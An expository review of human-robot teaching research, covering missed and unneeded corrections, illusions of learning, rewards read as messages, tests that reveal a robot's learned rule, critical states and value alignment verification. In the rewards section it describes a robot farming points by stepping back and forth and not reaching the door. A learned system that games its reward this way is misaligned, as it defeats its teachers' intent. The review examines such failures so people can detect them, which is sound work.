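They suggest that people expected a lot of the strong robot and stepped in at the first sign of trouble, but let the weak robot continue until it was clearly about to fail. With less than 5% of the path left, a moment's hesitation could be enough to miss the chance to step in. Unneeded corrections of the strong robot averaged 9.8%, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, so some participants must have interfered far more than others.

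The legibility of the arm's motion had no significant effect on how accurately people judged when to step in. With ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. This is unfortunate because the successful trials with illegible motion, in which the arm wandered towards the wrong holes before putting the shape in the right one, are the experiment's closest example of a strange solution that works.

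The experiment tests whether people catch visible failures, but not whether they can detect a wrong rule, because a robot that chose the correct hole for the wrong reason would have counted as successful.

### Figures that do not fit together

Wang and colleagues also report that 4.1% of the weak robot's uncorrected trials were failures, compared with 7.1% of the strong robot's, but these percentages conflict with the others in the paper. They advise researchers to be more careful about reading a lack of correction as approval when the robot is highly competent.

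Each supervisor of the weak robot saw 48 planned failures and 16 planned successes. Supervisors missed 11.3% of the failures, leaving about 5.4 uncorrected, and corrected 2% of the successes, leaving about 15.7 uncorrected. Failures therefore made up 26% of the uncorrected trials (5.4 of 21.1), not 4.1%. The same calculation for the strong robot gives 1%, not 7.1%.

Swapped labels could explain the conflict. If the 11.3% belongs to the strong robot and the 2.8% to the weak one, failures make up about 8% of the weak robot's uncorrected trials and 4% of the strong robot's. These figures are close to the printed percentages if the labels on those are swapped too. The number of corrections in the paper's appendix also fits swapped labels better than the printed ones.

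| | Failures among uncorrected trials (weak, strong) | Total corrections (weak, strong) |
|---|---|---|
| Printed in the paper | 4.1%, 7.1% | 1,411, 539 |
| Calculated from the printed error rates | 26%, 1% | 1,287, 608 |
| Calculated with the missed-correction rates swapped | 8%, 4% | 1,409, 567 |

A swap would mean that people missed more of the strong robot's failures, as the researchers had originally predicted. The swap is inferred from the arithmetic and has not been confirmed. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) summarises the experiment and mentions the earlier and unneeded corrections of competent robots but not the missed ones, possibly only for brevity.

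The published version is worth checking before anyone uses the advice about silence and competent robots, or says which robot's failures people miss more often. The finding about unneeded corrections doesn't depend on the disputed labels. It also seems safe to say that people missed some failures of both robots, even though they could see the correct hole on the board.

### When silence counts as approval

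Missed failures matter because some learning methods treat a correction as a sign that the robot was wrong and no correction as a sign that it was right. If the robot puts a red square into the blue hole while the teacher is looking at a phone, the software stores the movement as a good example of where red squares go. Further training makes the mistake more likely.

An unneeded correction does less damage than a missed one. The teacher takes over an arm that would have succeeded anyway, but still guides the shape to the right hole, so the robot receives a correct example. Wang and colleagues therefore consider it reasonable to design robots to reduce missed corrections, even if people then make more unneeded ones.

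How strongly a teacher's silence indicates success depends partly on how often the robot fails. Suppose people miss 5% of failures with either robot and never correct a success. In 64 trials with the weak robot, they would leave 2.4 failures and 16 successes uncorrected, so 13% of the uncorrected trials would be failures. With the strong robot, they would leave 0.8 failures and 48 successes uncorrected, so under 2% would be failures. A learning method given these rates could treat each uncorrected trial as 87% or 98% likely to be a success, instead of certain.

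Even that correction assumes that people miss failures at random. If they always miss the same kind, silence has the weakness already described for approval, because training removes only the failures they can see. Suppose 40 of the weak robot's 48 failures end in an obviously wrong hole, while the other eight look fine from where the teacher is standing. If the robot learns perfectly from this teacher's corrections and silences, it will succeed in 56 of 64 trials instead of 16, and the teacher will stay silent in all 64, including the eight failures.

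### Late corrections

A teacher's silence is even weaker evidence while the robot is moving, because the teacher may not have decided yet whether to step in. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald analysed a larger dataset from the Yale set-up, with 120 people, 7,435 trials and 3,585 corrections, and found that many people waited until the very end of the movement to step in.

The researchers trained a neural network to predict whether and when a person would correct the robot. It used seven features of the motion, including how directly the arm was heading for the correct hole, how efficient its path was and how steadily it moved. This network predicted corrections better than one that used efficiency alone. Leaving out the distance to the hole improved predictions in most tests, which suggests that people pay more attention to how an arm is moving than to how far it still has to go.

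The researchers measured most of the features relative to the correct hole. An arm that isn't heading straight for that hole may be taking an unusual route or going to the wrong one. The predictions improve in either case, so the study can't show how often people correct a robot that is merely moving in an unfamiliar way.

Timing did help predict where a person wanted the arm to go. A model given where the person had grabbed the gripper and which way they had first pushed it made better predictions when it was also given the time they had stepped in. The advantage disappeared once the data included the latest corrections. Timing also didn't help after the person had let go, since people usually released the gripper very near the hole they had in mind.

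The force of a correction is less useful. Learning methods often assume that people trade precision against physical effort, and Wang and colleagues interpret their results as supporting this. But the correlations between effort and precision in their six groups ranged from only 0.01 to 0.18. Even the strongest would account for about 3% of the variation, so how hard someone pushes is a poor guide to how precise the correction is.

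### Robots that only seem to learn

Nothing the Yale participants did could change the robot's next attempt. Other researchers have also used robots that don't learn, and people have adapted their teaching to them. Dallas and colleagues reviewed 20 teaching studies and compared how often each robot updated what it had learned with how often it appeared to. A robot might never update, or it might update once after the session, after each attempt, or continuously.

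In three of the studies, people mistook the robot's scripted behaviour for learning and changed their demonstrations in response, for example by exaggerating their actions or adjusting their timing. These changes took effort but couldn't improve the robot's later behaviour. Dallas and colleagues call this mistake an illusion of learning. They also describe an illusion of influence, where people can choose when and how to give feedback but the feedback has no lasting effect.

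A false impression can occasionally lead to better teaching. In a study by Hou and colleagues that the review covers, the robot learned only after all the demonstrations were over. In one condition it changed position between demonstrations, which made it look as if it was already learning. People in that condition thought it more important to vary their examples, and the robot performed better as a result.

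Teachers can also make the opposite mistake and conclude too early that a correction hasn't worked. A robot that updates continuously may look unchanged until the difference in its behaviour is large enough to see.

The evidence for these illusions is thin. Dallas and colleagues picked the 20 studies from the reference list of a single paper and didn't intend a systematic review. Only a few of the studies involved scripted robots, too few to show how common such illusions are, but they do show that a robot's responsiveness is poor evidence that it has learned anything.

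### What the teacher meant to teach

Even when a robot is learning, its teacher may be wrong about what it has learned. In the puzzle study described earlier, teachers did best when a program based its feedback on the difference between what they meant to teach and what the robot had learned.

There is only weak evidence that this works better than just telling teachers whether the robot has learned something. Richter and colleagues used a one-sided test, which counts only an improvement as evidence, and got a t-value of 1.66 with 98 degrees of freedom. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.10. The evidence that it works better than no feedback is stronger (p = 0.003).

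Richter and colleagues interpret the faster teaching as a sign of better understanding, although the teachers felt no surer of how the robot learned. Those who received the mismatch feedback felt less sure of how the program calculated its score (1.78 out of 5) than those who heard only whether the robot had learned something (2.24). All three groups were very frustrated, averaging above 4 out of 5.

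The mismatch score also has a gap. In one of the researchers' examples, somebody wants to teach "different shapes and colors" but shows three tokens with three colours and only two shapes. The robot learns the rule about colours but not the one about shapes. Richter and colleagues give this turn a mismatch of 0.5. According to their formula, however, the mismatch should be 0, because the robot learned one concept and the teacher had intended it:

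mismatch = 1 − (intended concepts learned) / (all concepts learned) = 1 − 1/1 = 0

The formula penalises a robot for learning something unintended but not for failing to learn something intended, and a teacher needs to know about both. Dividing by the number of concepts the teacher intended would give 1 − 1/2, or 0.5, for the missing rule about shapes. A program could report both scores.

The virtual robot stored its knowledge as a list of concepts, each marked as learned or not, so the program could look up what the robot had learned. This would be harder with a practical robot. Engineers have no such list for a robot trained on camera images, so they would first have to find out what it had learned, as the teacher was trying to do.

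### Rewards as messages

Teachers can also misjudge how a robot will use their scores. In 2019, Ho and colleagues argued that people use rewards and punishments to communicate with a learner, whereas many learning algorithms treat them as a quantity to maximize.

Suppose a teacher gives a robot two points for each step towards a door and takes one away for each step back. The teacher means "this way" and "not that way". A robot that only tries to collect points can step forwards and backwards forever, gaining one point with each round trip. It would get fewer points by going through the door if that ended the lesson. The teacher's advice is sound, but the robot treats the points as a reward to collect rather than as directions to the door.

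People also mean different things by the same score. *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies* (Georgiou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 36 people watched a robot play the card game Set. The robot had to find three cards out of twelve that were either all the same or all different in each of four features (number, shape, colour and fill). Participants scored every attempt from 1 to 10. The robot's choices were scripted, so everyone saw the same mistakes.

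Nearly everyone gave a correct set full marks. Wrong answers scored 4.2 on average, but people awarded partial credit in different ways. Nine considered only how many of the chosen cards belonged to the solution, seven considered only how many of the four features followed the rules, and the other 20 considered both. If the robot picked two cards from the solution and a third that broke the rules for every feature, it would score fairly well with the first group but get no credit from the second.

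The researchers then fitted a simple formula to each person's scores and used it to score ten million choices in a simulated eight-card game. They trained a separate neural network on each formula's scores. The best network solved 100% of new boards and the worst solved 3.2%, compared with about 1.8% for random choices. People who knew more about machine learning, or who had played Set before, did not produce significantly better networks.

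The range may be so wide because some marks are harder to learn from than others. A network can tell whether the features follow the rules from the three chosen cards alone, but to tell how many of those cards belong to the solution, it has to find the solution among all eight. Georgiou and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and their networks learned from formulas rather than directly from people. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a robot failed because of careless teaching, since these teachers had mostly been consistent and sensible.

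### A learner that shows its guess

A robot can also give its teacher feedback. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, proposed that the robot should predict the teacher's next action and show its prediction during the lesson. When the teacher picks up a toy, for instance, the robot looks at the box where it expects the toy to go. If it looks at the wrong box, the teacher can see a gap in its knowledge before finishing the example.

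In an online test, 87 people taught a virtual learner to sort objects into three bins. Objects in an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and those in an outer ring belonged in the bin of the same shape. People taught once without feedback and once with it. In the feedback round, the learner moved to the bin it predicted before the object went to the correct one.

Some learners started with a strong tendency to choose the nearest bin. This is much like the robot that takes the leftmost cup, because the rule works for every object in the inner ring but is no use for the others. When people could see the learner's guesses, they chose more examples from the outer ring, and the learner became more accurate.

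Other learners couldn't take shape into account, so they couldn't learn the second rule. With feedback, people gave them more examples, apparently persisting until they realised it was hopeless. These learners' performance fell slightly further short, but the teachers' estimates of how well they knew the shape rule became more accurate. Huang and colleagues compared what people believed with what the learner could do, which makes this stronger evidence about task understanding than most studies of teaching offer. But everyone taught without feedback first, so practice may have contributed to the improvement.

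The researchers then tried the idea with a real robot, a PR2, which turned its head towards the bin it expected. They didn't tell the 17 participants what the movement meant. Nine worked out that it was connected with what the robot believed. The others thought the robot was looking at where the object had come from, or nodding.

Among the nine teachers who understood the robot's gaze, feedback led to better examples and a more accurate robot. It also improved their estimates of what the robot knew, but only for the nearest-bin rule. Feedback did not help the other teachers. Almost nobody noticed that the head turned more slowly when the robot was less certain. Huang and colleagues treat these results as trends because the groups were small. Even so, half of teachers might misread the gaze if nobody explains it, and explaining it would take only a sentence.

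The scripted robots in the review by Dallas and colleagues also used gaze. An observer might not see any difference, but the PR2's gaze depended on what it had learned, so its errors could reveal something about that learning. A scripted gaze can look attentive throughout, whatever the robot has learned.

### Correcting a shortcut

A shortcut makes the teacher's job harder because the robot departs from the expected method before the teacher knows the result. If the robot loads a plate without rinsing it, the teacher can stop it, give it a low score or say nothing, and any of these may teach it the wrong lesson.

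Suppose the dishwasher would have cleaned the plate without a rinse. A teacher who takes the robot's arm and rinses the plate has then corrected a shortcut that would have worked. The correction still gives the robot a correct example, as unneeded corrections did in the Yale task, because the plate ends up clean. But the robot may also learn that rinsing is part of the task. And because the teacher stepped in, nobody finds out that the rinse was unnecessary, so the teacher has no reason to act differently next time.

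If a robot skips a step when loading the dishwasher and the plates come out with food on them, a teacher who said nothing has approved a shortcut that doesn't work. Somebody may notice the mistake when unloading the machine, but by then the robot may have treated a whole load of plates as good examples. Someone also has to realise that the missing step, not the detergent, left the plates dirty.

Whether to step in depends on how costly each mistake would be. Let p be the probability that the shortcut will fail, M the cost of letting it fail and U the cost of stopping it when it would have worked. Stepping in is better on average when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × U, or:

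p > U / (U + M)

If a failure would be nine times as bad as an unneeded correction, the teacher should step in whenever the chance of failure is above 10%. So someone who often corrects a successful robot isn't necessarily making poor decisions. For example, many unneeded corrections are justified when a robot carries a full coffee cup over a laptop.

But U is easy to underestimate. If skipping the rinse saves half a minute per plate, stopping the robot once seems to waste almost no time. If the correction teaches the robot to rinse ten plates a day for a year, it adds about 30 hours of work. When a failure would do little harm and be easy to see, as with one dirty plate, it makes more sense to let the robot finish and inspect the result.

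People in the Yale study made more unneeded corrections when the robot was skilled, which gives some reason to expect teachers to misjudge whether a step skipped by a skilled robot matters. Skilled robots are also more likely to find shortcuts that work. However, the Yale arm skipped no steps, so its supervisors never had to make that judgement.

When a teacher can only score the whole attempt, the score is hard to interpret. A 5 out of 10 for putting an unrinsed plate in the dishwasher might mean that the plate was half clean, or that the teacher disliked the method or wasn't sure. Scoring the result and the method separately would remove some of this ambiguity, provided the teacher waits until the dishwasher has finished before scoring the result.

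## Choosing what the teacher sees: examples, tests and questions

A teacher who can't follow how a robot loads the dishwasher can still test it by giving it plates with dried egg on them and inspecting the plates afterwards. In this kind of test, the teacher changes the situation and compares what the robot does with what it would do under each rule it might be following. The teacher does need to know which results would count for or against each rule.

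### One swap against a hundred successes

Take the robot whose lessons always had the red cup on the left. Suppose the teacher starts out thinking that "take the red cup" and "take the leftmost cup" are equally likely. There are two cups, and the arm follows its rule in 95% of attempts and takes the other cup by mistake in the rest. Bayes' rule updates the odds after each attempt:

new odds = old odds × P(what the robot did | red rule) / P(what the robot did | leftmost rule)

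In the usual arrangement, the robot takes the red cup with probability 0.95 under either rule. The fraction is 0.95 / 0.95, or 1, so the odds don't change. Even after a hundred successes, the teacher should still give each rule a 50% chance.

Now the teacher swaps the cups, and the robot takes the red one from the right. The probability of this was 0.95 under the red rule and 0.05 under the leftmost rule. The fraction is 19, so a single attempt moves the odds in favour of the red rule from even to 19 to 1, a probability of 95%. A second success with the cups swapped would make them 361 to 1. If the robot had taken the blue cup instead, the odds would have been 19 to 1 in favour of the leftmost rule.

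The hundred successes are still useful, because they show that the arm is reliable. If it followed its rule only 70% of the time, one swap would multiply the odds by just 2.3, and the teacher would need four successes in a row to get past 19 to 1. If the arm knocks both cups over, the teacher learns nothing about its rule, as long as this is equally likely under either rule. So it makes sense to wait until a robot is fairly skilled before testing what it is trying to do.

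### Rules nobody thought of

The calculation covers only the rules on the teacher's list. Suppose the red cup is also the largest. A robot that has learned "take the largest cup" is as likely to pass the swap test as one that has learned "take the red cup". If all three rules were equally likely at first, the probability of the red rule after one successful swap is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.95 + 0.05), or 49%. A teacher who left the size rule off the list would calculate 95% from the same attempt.

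Shuffling the cups helps rule out some rules that nobody has listed. In a row of four, any rule that always picks the same position, such as "second from the right" or "nearest the door", has a one-in-four chance of picking the red cup after each random shuffle. The chance that it does so ten times running is about one in a million. But the red cup is still the largest after every shuffle, so the teacher also has to bring in a small red cup and a big blue one.

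Tests of learned policies in changed scenes have similar limits. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) reports tests of two policies on five simulated tasks in which two objects traded places. One policy had learned by imitation, and the other added corrections learned from reward. Both did well in the layout used for training but scored 0% on all five tasks after the swap. The paper's explanation is that the new layouts were too far from anything in the training data.

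A score of 0% is a good reason not to leave the robot alone in that kitchen, but, as with the arm that reached for the missing salad dressing, it doesn't show whether the robot has the wrong goal or can't carry out the right one. Xing and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring success and reliance on the shortcut separately. People scored how strongly each policy tended to do the wrong task when the misleading cue was present. For the real arm that had linked its task to the camera position, this score fell from 0.6 to 0 after the researchers added demonstrations with a third object. Success reached only 0.75, so the remaining failures must have had another cause.

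In the simulated tests, policies stopped taking the shortcut before they could do the task. Someone who counted only successes would have recorded zero before and after this change and missed the improvement. Someone watching could see it because, in the changed scene, taking the shortcut looked different from attempting the task.

Large policies are harder to test because many different features could mislead them. Xing and colleagues instructed three policies, all trained on a huge pool of robot recordings, to put a spoon on a towel in simulation. All three instead picked up a can of Coke, a task from another part of the pool. The researchers acknowledge that they can't say which features such policies rely on, so a tester may not know what to vary. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) notes that more training data helps only if it adds the relevant variation, and the same is true of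 tests.

### What teachers should watch

Teachers often check a robot by having it repeat what they have just shown it. Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, compared this with other kinds of feedback. They measured teaching efficiency, the share of situations the robot can handle divided by the number of demonstrations it received. If a robot can handle 80% of situations after four demonstrations, its teacher scores 20%.

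In their first experiment, 30 people with no background in robotics guided a small robot arm through a maze by hand. The robot had to learn to reach the goal from anywhere in a starting zone, and the researchers tested it from 140 points. Without feedback, only seven people taught it reasonably well. When participants could see a map after each demonstration showing which of the 140 attempts had succeeded, median efficiency rose from 7.6% to 13.4%. Adding rules about where to demonstrate next raised it only slightly further, to 14%.

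Most tasks can't be drawn on one map, so the second experiment used a real robot arm that had to remove plants from a tray and drop them in a bin. The tray had 100 positions, and each attempt took about 25 seconds. The teachers were 36 people from a plant nursery, in four groups of nine. Each person taught the task three times, for up to 15 minutes a time.

| What the teacher saw during the lesson | Mean efficiency | Demonstrations that added little | Plants left untaught |
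|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.8% | 54 | 499 |
| A replay of the case just taught | 13.9% | 51 | 619 |
| Attempts at the four corners and the centre | 23.5% | 6 | 827 |
| Attempts the teacher chose | 15.3% | 39 | 485 |

The five fixed test positions produced significantly higher efficiency than any of the alternatives. Sena and Howard report an improvement of about 169%, but the mean was about 1.7 times that of the other groups, an improvement of roughly 70%.

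A replay shows the robot in a situation it has just learned from, so people learn little from it about how the robot will do in other situations. Replays did help people spot their own mistakes, and the replay group was the only one in which nobody demonstrated the wrong plant.

The group that chose its own tests did not do significantly better than the group that got no feedback during the lesson. Sena and Howard conclude that novices can't be expected to know how to test for generalisation without training. A teacher working alone may therefore not think of the cup swap.

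The last column complicates the result. With nine teachers, three sessions and 100 plants per session, each group had 2,700 plants. If the totals cover every session, the group with fixed tests left about 31% of its plants untaught, compared with 18% for the group that saw nothing. The fixed-test group's robots learned more from each demonstration but finished with larger gaps. Five attempts at 25 seconds each take over two minutes, so these teachers may have run out of time. They may also have stopped too early because five successes looked convincing. The experiment supports sampling new cases as a way to teach the robot more with each demonstration, but it doesn't show that the teachers knew when the robot was ready.

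In simulations from Huang's thesis, *Optimizing for Robot Transparency* (2019), modelled teachers who got no feedback significantly overestimated what the learner could do, which suggests that human teachers are likely to do the same.

### Examples that give away a goal

Software can also choose what people watch. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) wanted passengers to be able to anticipate how a self-driving car would behave in new traffic. The car's objective was a weighted sum of five quantities, including its distance from other cars and how much it accelerated. An aggressive car and a cautious one drive the same way on an empty road. When another car is in the lane they need to enter, the aggressive car speeds up and cuts in front, while the cautious one brakes and merges behind.

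The software picks traffic situations that should make the viewer most confident of the car's true objective. If θ stands for one possible set of weights, the viewer's belief follows the same rule as in the cup example:

P(θ | examples) ∝ P(θ) × P(example 1 | θ) × P(example 2 | θ) × …

The difficult part of choosing examples is predicting what a person would infer from each one. A perfect viewer would rule out every objective whose best path differed at all from the one the car took. One example was enough for this viewer, because each objective led to a slightly different path. Real people can't see such small differences, so the researchers tried five models of less exact viewers. In one, the viewer rules out an objective only if its best path lies more than a set distance from the path in the example.

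The researchers tested the models with 161 people, who watched the chosen examples and then picked the car's path from four options in each of six new situations. They also rated their confidence, which raised their score if they were right and lowered it if they were wrong. The distance-based model did best and beat the perfect-viewer model (p = 0.025), but the researchers picked it as the best of the five after seeing the scores, which makes the comparison look stronger than it is. The distance-based model's examples did not do significantly better than eight randomly chosen ones (p = 0.23).

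This was because some examples misled people. People who had seen the car merge in front of other cars, but never behind them, assumed it would always merge in front. They predicted its merging worse than people who had seen neither kind of merge. The number of examples was almost uncorrelated with how well people did (r = 0.03).

Huang and colleagues then changed the software so that its examples also covered the different manoeuvres the car could choose. These examples did significantly better than the random ones, but only just (p = 0.049), and the researchers note that they did not correct the p-value for the number of comparisons they made. Random examples that covered every manoeuvre did not do significantly better than the original random set.

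The method's main limitation for a teacher, as with the feedback in the puzzle study, is that the software must already have a description of what the robot has learned. In this study, the researchers had written the car's objective themselves. The method is better suited to introducing people to a robot that engineers already understand.

### Moments when the choice matters

For most of a drive on an open road, it hardly matters whether a car drifts slightly left or right. It matters a great deal when the car in front brakes hard. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, call situations of the second kind critical and suggest showing people what the robot does in them. Many learned policies come with an estimate of how well things will turn out after each possible action. A situation is critical if:

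highest estimate − average estimate > t

The engineer chooses the threshold t. Suppose a robot carrying coffee across an empty floor estimates the values of its four possible movements as 10, 10, 9 and 9, so the gap is 0.5. Beside a laptop, it estimates them as 10, −10, −10 and −10, so the gap is 15.

The robot uses its own estimates to decide which moments are critical, so it may make three kinds of error. It may choose the wrong action at a critical moment, treat a harmless moment as critical or fail to recognise a critical one. The researchers tested how people respond to these errors with 72 participants and the video game Pong. People trusted the program much less when they saw it choose a wrong action, but neither a missing critical moment nor an unnecessary one significantly lowered their trust. Viewers can only notice a missing moment if they realise that it should have been shown.

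In the main study, 60 people judged two simulated drivers, one trained for 10,000 rounds and the other for 3,000. The two crashed about equally often, once per 700 time steps and once per 640 respectively, but the less trained driver failed in a few simple situations that the other could handle. A third of participants saw each driver in ten critical situations, a third saw a one-minute recording, and a third saw randomly chosen situations. All participants then said how likely they would be to take control in nine test situations.

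Only the people who had seen critical situations were significantly more inclined to take over from the worse driver than from the better one (p = 0.001). This is some of the best evidence that choosing what people watch can improve their judgement, because they were comparing two drivers of known quality. But they were less inclined than the others to take control overall, including from the worse driver. Both drivers also had the same goal, so the study tested whether people could recognise weaker skill.

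This method would probably miss the red-cup problem. The software gathered its critical situations from the robot's ordinary driving. If it did the same for a robot that had only ever encountered the red cup on the left, the situations it gathered would not include one with the cups swapped. The critical moment would be the reach, and the teacher would see the robot correctly take the red cup.

Huang and colleagues ask whether people should trust a policy that performs very well in training but treats the wrong situations as critical. They leave the question open, but suspect that people shouldn't, because the policy will probably fail in situations it hasn't met.

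### Letting people ask

A viewer who suspects that a robot is following the wrong rule may want to see what it does in a particular situation. In *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents*, Qian and Unhelkar (2022) let people set up a scene on a screen and ask what the robot would do in it. They define a person's knowledge of a robot as the share of all situations in which the person would correctly predict its next action. Someone who believed that the leftmost-cup robot was after the red cup would score 100% on the lesson arrangement alone, but 25% across all positions of the red cup in a row of four, with each position counted equally.

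Twenty-four people each learned about three simulated robots: one that rescued patients, one that moved between doors and one that sorted rubbish. For one robot, software chose all 25 examples, using the method from the driving-style study. For another, participants designed all 25 themselves. For the third, they could combine their own examples with some from new software. They then took an exam in which they had to predict the robot's action in 20 new situations.

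The average score was 75%. On the rubbish-sorting robot, people with the mixture got 90% right and people with only the software's examples got 68%, but each group had only eight people. Across all three robots, the teaching method had no significant effect on how well people predicted the robots' actions (p = 0.17) or understood their aims (p = 0.22). People who asked all the questions themselves did about as well as those with the mixture. Qian and Unhelkar suggest that people may know better than software what they haven't understood.

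This seems to conflict with the results for the nursery workers, who got little benefit from choosing their own tests. One possible reason for the difference is that asking about a simulated robot took a few clicks, whereas each real attempt took 25 seconds of a 15-minute lesson. The participants in the simulations also knew they had a puzzle to solve. The nursery workers already knew what the robot was supposed to do, and may have felt less need to look for another explanation.

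In the exam, many people found the robot with the doors the hardest to understand, although it had only 400 possible situations, compared with about 80,000 for the rubbish sorter. The researchers think this was because the robot did things people didn't expect, such as driving backwards.

Software that chooses the examples needs a list of what the viewer might believe. Qian and Unhelkar's program used between 24 and 32 candidate beliefs for each robot, which it made by rearranging the weights in the robot's objective. If a viewer has an idea that isn't on the list, the program doesn't look for examples that would correct it. Letting viewers ask their own questions can cover such ideas, but only those they think to ask about.

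### A driving test for robots

All these methods rely on a person to decide whether the robot has passed. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, instead looked for short tests that would prove a robot is aligned. They call a robot aligned in a given environment if, wherever it starts, its policy earns as much of the human's reward as the best possible policy would. A looser definition allows it to fall short by up to a small amount ε.

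To see how a few questions can cover many situations, suppose the robot gives each cup a score:

score = a × (1 if the cup is red) + b × (1 if the cup is leftmost)

The robot always takes the cup with the highest score. When the red cup is on the left, it scores a + b and the others score 0, so taking it shows that a + b > 0. When the red cup is elsewhere, it scores a and the leftmost cup scores b, so taking it shows that a > b. Adding the two inequalities gives 2a > 0, so a is positive. Together, these two observations prove that the robot will take the red cup from a row of any length that contains exactly one red cup. The teacher already has the first observation from the lessons and needs only one swap to get the second.

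The proof depends on two assumptions that Brown and colleagues also make. The robot must consistently pursue some reward, and the tester must know every feature that the reward depends on. An arm that is only 95% reliable breaks the first assumption, so the swap gives odds of 19 to 1 instead of a proof. If the reward also depends on size and the tester doesn't know this, the second assumption fails and the two observations are no longer conclusive.

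The researchers get their guarantees by asking about the robot's reward, its estimates of future reward or which of two complete paths it prefers. In one small simulated world, where a robot had to cross an island without entering the water, two questions about paths were enough. A tester who can only ask what the robot would do in a given situation cannot prove exact alignment, because the robot might act differently the next time. A teacher watching a robot arm is usually in this position. The researchers offer three rules of thumb for choosing which situations to ask about. The one based on critical states needed considerably more questions than the other two because many of its questions tested the same thing.

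They also built tests from preferences between pairs of simulated drives. When a computer simulated the human, one six-question test separated aligned from misaligned drivers without error. In a first trial with real people's preferences, the resulting test was right 72% of the time. People are less consistent than a formula, and they may care about things missing from the list of features.

Brown and colleagues also prove that two queries can be enough to verify alignment across an infinite family of environments. But a query here means building a special test environment and reading off what the robot would do at every point in it, and no teacher could get that much information from two attempts.

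### When nobody can follow the steps

A changed scene is the most useful of these tests when a robot is too fast or too strange to follow, because the teacher can often judge by the result alone. The teacher could give Scheutz's imaginary furniture builder a manual for a chest with one drawer fewer. If it still built the old chest, it evidently wasn't using the manual, and the teacher could see that without understanding its grippers. If it built the new one, the teacher could load the drawers to find out whether the chest's unusual joints held. Sena and Howard's five test positions work the same way, since anyone can see whether a plant has ended up in the bin.

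Path questions don't require anyone to follow the robot at work either, but few learned arms can answer them. With critical states and free questions, the viewer has to follow a little more, because they must recognise one action at one moment. They can do this with a fast robot if the software shows a still picture, though it is harder when four arms move at once. Viewers have to follow the most in the driving-style examples, because they must work out the car's goal from its whole path.

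Judging a robot by its results can miss problems that nobody inspects for. The fusion controller described earlier, for example, would have passed any test of the gas alone. A robot that uses a strange method may therefore need a separate check for damage, even after it has succeeded in several changed scenes.

Rare situations are the hardest to cover. If a robot passes all of 100 randomly chosen tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3% (the usual 95% limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests). A situation that comes up once in a thousand attempts has a 90% chance of never appearing in those 100 tests. To bring the limit down to one failure in a thousand, the teacher would need about 3,000 successes in a row. A simulator could run that many tests overnight, but the results would count only if the robot behaved the same way in the real kitchen.
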